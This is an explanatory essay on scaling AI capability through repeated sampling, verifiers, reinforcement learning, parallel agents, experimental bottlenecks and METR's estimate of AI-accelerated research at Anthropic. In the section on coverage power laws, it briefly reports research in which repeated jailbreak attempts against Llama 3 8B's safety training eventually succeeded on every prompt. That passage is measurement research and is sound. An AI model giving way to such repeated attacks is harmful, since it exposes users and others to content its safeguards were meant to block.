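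An earlier attempt allows a rough comparison. Anthropic had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to resolve the hypothesis. It failed, but found a new result on a related question, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. Several things had changed by November. Alpöge's timeline runs for 41 days and starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so new ideas had become available. Alpöge was guiding the work, and djbinder writes of "internal Claude models" in the plural, so more than one version may have taken part. Longer thought is therefore one of four possible explanations for the difference.

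The proof was unpredicted by almost any standard. Mowshowitz notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before the announcement. But they were guessing a date for a single problem, one that needs a long chain of correct steps. A model whose error rate halves every few months can go from having almost no chance of solving such a problem to being likely to solve it within a year. Until near the end, all its attempts would have looked like failures, so forecasters would have had little warning.

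## What more copies and repeated attempts allow

A company that can run one copy of a model can usually run thousands. The copies share the same parameters, and if they work separately, none takes more serial steps than a single copy would. More copies do give more chances of a correct answer, because a language model normally picks its tokens partly at random. Two copies can answer the same question differently, and one may be right where the other is wrong.

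### Coverage

Suppose that one attempt solves a problem with probability p. Then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Averaging this over a set of problems gives the coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
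|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 independent attempts. If a thousand copies each make one attempt at the same time, all the attempts finish in the time the slowest copy takes.

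In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix real faults in published software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system then available solved 43% with one. Several attempts by a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt by a stronger model. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the faults for about $11, while one attempt by GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

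The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt at each, and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. That is a 300-fold gain, but it is much smaller than it would have been if every problem had the same 0.02% chance of being solved on each attempt. In that case, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference. On any single problem, the chance of total failure shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula says. But average coverage over a whole test usually follows

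−log(coverage) ≈ a · k^(−b)

which improves far more slowly. When coverage is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. With b at 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve that share.

The cause is a heavy tail of very hard problems. The first attempts solve most of the easier ones, so later attempts go increasingly to problems on which p is tiny. If the success rates in a test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten attempts. If every problem had a success rate of one half, that share would be about 0.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found an exception that fits this account. When attackers repeatedly tried to get past the safety training of Llama 3 8B, every prompt eventually worked. There was no tail of very hard cases, and failures fell faster than a power law.

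Larger models need fewer attempts to solve the same share of problems at least once. Brown and colleagues found that, within a model family, a smaller model needed a roughly fixed multiple of a larger model's attempts over the tested range. Krajewski and colleagues found on a programming test that extra attempts helped more when a model had more training compute. Sometimes extra attempts don't help at all. Eight models from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the competition programming problems in 10,000 attempts each, perhaps because their training text contained less code.

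Repeated attempts can't create an out-of-reach ability in the strict sense, because the definition already allows the smaller system any number of attempts. But they can make a rare success dependable, if someone recognises the success when it occurs.

### The need for a checker

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. When a computer can check each attempt, as with a proof in Lean or a program with good tests, it can pick out a correct one, so higher coverage means more problems solved. For most other questions, a computer can't reliably tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

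Brown and colleagues used 128 problems from MATH, a collection of mathematics questions, to measure how often a model produces a right answer that is then not chosen. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 126 of them, but the best available method of choosing among the answers picked a right one for only 53. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which a right answer was chosen rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

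The methods were a majority vote, a second network that scored each answer, and a vote weighted by those scores. Voting stalls because more copies make the most common answer more certain to win, even when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and its most common wrong answer 5% of the time. The right answer might win by luck among 100 attempts, but among 10,000 it gets about 100 votes against 500 and practically never wins.

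Some of the 126 right answers were presumably lucky guesses, since the test checked only the final answer. But the researchers read 105 of the same model's successful solutions to easier school problems and found that more than 90% followed valid steps. A better checker would therefore probably have had valid solutions to select.

For most accepted answers to be right, an imperfect checker must accept wrong answers at a lower rate than the model produces right ones. Suppose a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. On average, a thousand attempts produce one right answer and about ten wrong ones that the checker accepts. About 9% of the accepted answers are then right, and making a million attempts would not change that share.

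Real checkers have such faults. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave different results for the same program from one run to the next. The tests in the programming competition set rejected solutions known to be correct for 35 of 122 problems. Lean is far more reliable, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for error.

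### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can build some of a checker's benefit into the model itself. The model attempts each training problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A model that succeeds on its first attempt is far more useful than a base model that needed a hundred. Comparing the two models' coverage, the share of problems each solves at least once in many attempts, is one way to test whether the trained model can do anything the base model could not.

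Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions further trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The further-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its further-trained version.

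The base models might have been guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 right answers and 23 of the trained model's 25. Programs that must pass a set of tests are also hard to guess, and the result was the same there. The base model also already gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen coverage.

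An invented case with two problems shows how training can raise scores and lower coverage at once:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 50% | 95% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0.01% |
| Average, one attempt | 26% | 48% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 51% |

After training, the model solves more problems when it gets one attempt, but fewer when 256 copies try each problem and a checker picks out any correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts are worth making on problems like B, since a model that already gets a problem right the first time gains little from a second try.

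The loss of coverage doesn't show that training taught nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that ordinary training mostly uses problems where coverage can hardly increase. The model typically makes eight attempts at a problem. One success suggests a success rate of about one in eight, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. More training on that problem can't add coverage, but it still concentrates the model on a few solutions. Averaged over two mathematics tests, the score for one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

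During this training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but a larger number went from solved to unsolved, which hid the gain. Part of the gain may be luck, because a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time. An experiment by Chen and colleagues is more convincing. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their full method solved three more of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME but hardly changed coverage on two larger tests.

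### Problems that the base model never solved

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning goes further comes from ProRL (2025), which trains for much longer than usual and takes steps to keep the model exploring. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested that claim question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts on some puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

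With repeated attempts, the starting model could also do much of what looked new when each model had only one. On a hard puzzle about colouring graphs, ProRL succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. The first ProRL model kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tried. Those three are good candidates for a real but small extension of what the starting model could do. ProRL's starting model had already learned from the reasoning of a stronger model, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add.

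In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming task with an invented language, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A model with 4 billion parameters failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions did not help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case passed, and after this warm-up returned to all-or-nothing rewards. The model solved under 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, after which its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

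Those 12,800 failures don't rule out a success rate for the base model of up to about one in 4,000, which 10,000 attempts would probably have revealed. But raising so low a rate to near-certainty on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is more than most people mean by sharpening. The trained models still did badly when a problem needed an unconventional approach. The earlier test *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where reinforcement learning improved familiar skills but left accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

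Partial credit mattered because of how the training works. A common method compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (spread of rewards in the group)

If all the attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. By the coverage formula, eight attempts at a problem with p = 0.001 include a success only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore gets almost no signal from the problems that would extend what a model can do.

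Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by using worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on worked solutions to them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method needed only a few dozen examples, but the new reasoning came from outside the model, so the result supports a mixture of methods more than reinforcement learning alone.

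### What would settle the dispute

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none combined the two correctly in 9,600 attempts at the test problems.

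Reinforcement learning did not improve two of these models, but it raised the third to a 48% success rate. According to the training records, the third model had already solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once, in a total of 128,000 attempts. Those few successes were enough for reinforcement learning to start from, and the other two models had none. After 100 worked examples of combined operations, all three models improved with reinforcement learning.

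This may also explain a conflict between earlier experiments. Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended short combinations to longer ones but could not produce combinations when the model started with none. Both results make sense if the models in Yuan's experiments occasionally produced a combination by chance and those in *Select and Improve* did not. Qu's tiny models and artificial task can't confirm that, though.

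The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that making familiar steps more reliable can allow long solutions that were previously out of reach. If training raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 99%, the success rate on a task of 200 unchecked steps rises from below one in a billion to 13%. The steps are the same, but no practical number of copies of the old model would have finished the task.

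A decisive test of whether training adds a new ability would start by running the base model many times on each problem. If it fails n times in a row, its success rate is probably below 3/n, so 100,000 straight failures would suggest a rate below about one in 33,000. The problems would need a checker that lucky guesses can't pass, and the training would have to use no teacher. Researchers would then compare the base and trained models on each problem, since gains and losses cancel in an average. To show that training also created a new mechanism, they would have to look inside the network.

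Nobody has done all of this on a large model. As of late 2026, the published experiments, mostly on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, indicate that ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and often loses some of their rare successes. It can do more than this when the training keeps hard problems within the model's reach. Outsiders don't know whether this holds for the strongest models, because only the companies that make them can draw thousands of answers from their base models.

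### Copies that work together

Copies can also divide a task instead of all attempting the whole of it. Bostrom's collective superintelligence would work this way, but some tasks divide badly. If a share s of the work has to happen in order and n copies split the rest perfectly, the team needs

s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one copy would take. With s at 20%, ten copies finish 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can finish more than five times as fast. Communication adds to the cost. Ten copies form 45 pairs that might need to exchange messages, and a hundred form 4,950.

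*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team, giving them the same tools and similar token budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate enquiries, a team with a coordinator scored about 80% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored roughly 40% to 70% lower than a single agent, partly because messages between agents used up tokens that a single agent could spend on reasoning. Because the budgets were similar, the comparison tested the effect of organising agents into teams rather than the effect of adding tokens. A team with ten times the tokens of a single agent might have done better on either task.

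In a similar experiment with people, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game over the internet in 1999 against more than 50,000 people, who had a day to vote on each move. Kasparov won after four months. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, largely because strong players published their analysis and others could test it before voting. That discussion served as a checker of sorts, and the crowd would probably have played much worse by voting without it. Even so, at least in that game, the crowd's size did not make up for Kasparov's greater skill.

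A better model can also make a large team of agents unnecessary. OpenAI had used swarms of 10,000 agents on mathematics before October 2026, when it released 372 results. Leech and colleagues conclude from the average computation per result that swarms of that size did not produce these results.

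## What holds a faster mind back

A faster mind or a larger team of copies cannot make a laboratory mouse age sooner. The technology writer Kevin Kelly based a well-known objection to sudden leaps in machine ability on such delays. On his blog, The Technium, he quotes an essay's claim that even humans could probably solve the remaining difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly calls the belief behind this claim "thinkism", the idea that people can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough.

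Kelly argues that thinking alone can't solve problems such as cancer, ageing and nuclear fusion. Nobody could work out how a cell ages by reading all the existing scientific literature, because the answer isn't in it. He writes that a mind without experiments, prototypes and failures can have "thoughts but not results". He still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and even to ask questions that no human would. He only denies that the discoveries would come instantly, so the disagreement is about how long they would take.

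### Ways around the wait

A fast mind might simulate an experiment instead of running it. This works where people already know the governing laws well, as engineers do for airflow over a wing. People don't know the laws governing an ageing cell that well, so someone has to measure what goes into the simulation. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, often saves biologists months of laboratory work, but it learned from more than 100,000 shapes that biologists had measured over about half a century. A faster mind could have written such a program earlier, though probably not before most of those measurements existed.

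A faster mind could also choose its experiments better. Suppose that one of 1,024 chemicals in a mixture causes a reaction, and that each test takes a day. Testing the chemicals one at a time takes about 512 days on average. Testing half the mixture, then half of whichever half caused the reaction, and so on, finds the chemical in ten days. Each test still takes a day, but the second method needs about a fiftieth as many. However, a yes-or-no result can't reliably rule out more than half the list, so an experimenter who knows nothing about the chemicals can't guarantee an answer in fewer than ten successive tests.

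Kelly's objection has almost no force in fields that need no experiments, such as mathematics. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed computation, and the proof also needed some human guidance, but none of this work required physical experiments.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes these differences between fields with a term adapted from economics. In a 2024 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he proposes to talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more gets done if intelligence increases a little and everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, and for each field one can similarly ask what runs out once intelligence is plentiful.

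### Amdahl's law

The limit on copies that divide a task also applies to one mind that gets faster at only part of its work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the argument in 1967, when he was considering machines with many processors. If a share f of a job is thinking, which becomes k times as fast, and the rest is waiting, which takes as long as before, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

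If thinking takes up 90% of a job and becomes 1,000 times as fast while the other 10% stays the same, the job takes 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009 of its old time, which makes it 9.9 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the job would be only 10 times as fast.

| Share of the job that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
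| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Kelly's point survives in the upper rows. But the formula assumes that the waiting stays the same, and a cleverer worker might shorten it by running fewer experiments. If the waiting shrinks by a factor of m, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f)/m + f/k)

If thinking takes 90% of the time on a task and waiting takes the rest, making the thinking 1,000 times as fast speeds up the whole task 9.9 times. Halving the waiting as well raises the speed-up to 20, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to 92. With the waiting unchanged, making the thinking another thousand times as fast raises the speed-up only to 10.

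Amodei expects powerful AI to make biological discovery at least ten times as fast, so that the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. This can happen only if the waiting that AI can't remove takes no more than a tenth of the time biologists need now. That may be achievable, but most of the gain would have to come from better experiments, because biologists spend much of their time waiting for living things.

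The formula also assumes that the job stays the same. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster would presumably move towards problems that consist mostly of thinking, which people may have neglected because they take too long.

### Whether thought can replace computing power

People have measured these limits best in AI research. Most experiments there are training runs, and the available chips limit how fast those runs finish. People disagree about how much better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

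Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose that computing power becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers' labour, and that a company responds by using σ% more labour for each unit of computing power. A high σ means that labour easily replaces computing power, while a σ of zero means that the company needs the two in fixed proportions. A common formula for the output of research is

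output = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is labour, including any done by AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. Both start at 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L · C. The table shows how output grows if labour increases while computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
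| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 4.6 | about 330 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 matches the 50% row of the previous table, because Amdahl's law is a special case of this formula. For any σ below 1, there is a ceiling that more thought cannot raise.

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got incompatible results depending on how they measured computing power. When they used each company's total computing power for research, σ was about 2.6. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best models, which grew over the period, σ was about zero. By the table, a thousandfold increase in labour would multiply research output by about 330 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

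Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can trust the results of small experiments. A clever team can do without many chips if small models are enough to test its ideas, but if some ideas help only at large scale, it has to run large experiments to find them. The earlier comparison of transformers with older networks supports the second possibility, since the saving depended on how much compute the developer had. Four companies over ten years is also very little data, and none of them had researchers who worked a thousand times faster.

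Estimates of how much AI already helps individual researchers are similarly uncertain. According to METR's *Notes*, Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In an analysis for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa estimates what this increase implies for different values of σ, which measures how easily code can replace the rest of a researcher's work. If σ is below about 0.5, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, but the researcher gets only 2.75 times as much done because the other work becomes the bottleneck. If σ is 3, coding need only have become 4.2 times as fast, because researchers now spend nearly twice as much of their time on it.

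### How well models choose experiments

If better judgement can save computing power, we should be able to measure the saving directly. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 language models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model or person only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote the code for everyone and ran it on a single H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

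They then compared how much chip time Claude Opus 5.5 and the best expert on each task needed to reach the same score. The experts needed 2.3 times as much, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. In the 90% example above, cutting the waiting time by a factor of 2.3 would raise the total speed-up from 9.9 to about 23.

Since December 2025 this efficiency has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how much of the budget a model used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no clear acceleration. So recent models' speed in reaching an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to surpass it. Part of this difference comes from how efficiency is measured, since a model that passes the expert's best score gets credit only for how early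 it did so.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking between experiments saves chip time. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking after each experiment until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the next result had arrived. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more to run. The 95% range runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. If the true figure is near 1.38, more thinking can replace some chip time, but at a modest rate.

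The tasks were easier to check than most frontier research. Every model got a quick and reliable score after each experiment, and when the researchers withheld the scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

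Every component of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified was already in the literature. The same was true of the human submissions, which weakens this as evidence against the models, and most people would struggle to invent a new method with 40 hours on one chip.

The researchers chose the problems themselves, so *TasteVal* doesn't test the judgement of what is worth studying. That judgement is hard to score because experts often disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from experienced researchers' preferences within 92 pairs of AI safety proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what people published in 2026. The models matched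 the broad directions of the published work but did far worse on its concrete approaches. Both tests use human choices as the standard, so they would count an excellent idea that nobody else had as a mistake.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

A whole company's speed depends on all of this at once. In autumn 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but AI companies do supply it with tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

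METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a measured ratio of 1.9, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8, and adds that METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

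*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR as attributing "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration to AI, and concludes that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. A rough check gives the same answer, since progress is 1.9 times as fast overall and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysis is done, and that including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would understate its progress.

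The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up of late 2025. One candidate is the one-off gain from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist dated to the same months. METR believes AI labour has since become the main cause, but outsiders can't check its reasons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to keep it from other AI developers, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figures support some acceleration fairly well, but the 80% is an informed guess.

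If METR is right, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but had no part in the study, makes a rough calculation:

1. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
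2. Better methods need both labour and experiments. With σ at 1 and equal weights, output grows as the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps ten times as much as without AI.

Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. That is close to the thought experiment about a faster mind, but a tenfold gain in working speed has only about doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits, but people are poor judges of this. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed the AI tools of the time had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower.

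In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the doubling rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, because if σ were near zero, no amount of extra labour could have doubled progress. But Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and the present evidence can't exclude this. In the table of elasticities, ten times the labour multiplies output by 2.7 if σ is 0.8 and by 3.2 if σ is 1, a difference much smaller than METR's range of uncertainty. With unlimited labour, output never rises above 16 times its starting level if σ is 0.8, but has no limit if σ is 1.

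METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't assess the part of the study most relevant to how far the speed-up could go.

### The fields that would change most

A faster mind would change mathematics and much of theoretical computer science most, because a computer can check the results and the work needs almost nothing else from the world. Finding flaws in software is similar, although people then have to install the repairs. AI research comes next. Its experiments take time and money, but better judgement can reduce the number needed, and a company can buy more chips.

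Medicine would probably change least at first. Suppose that each attempt at a drug against ageing takes one year of planning, three years of tests on mice and six years of trials on people, and that researchers usually succeed on the fourth attempt, after 40 years. Thinking a thousand times faster without choosing better drugs would only cut this to about 36 years, while picking the right drug first would cut it to 10 even at the old speed. A fast mind that could name all four drugs at the start, and pay to test them side by side, would need about 9 years, mostly to wait for the people in the trials to age.
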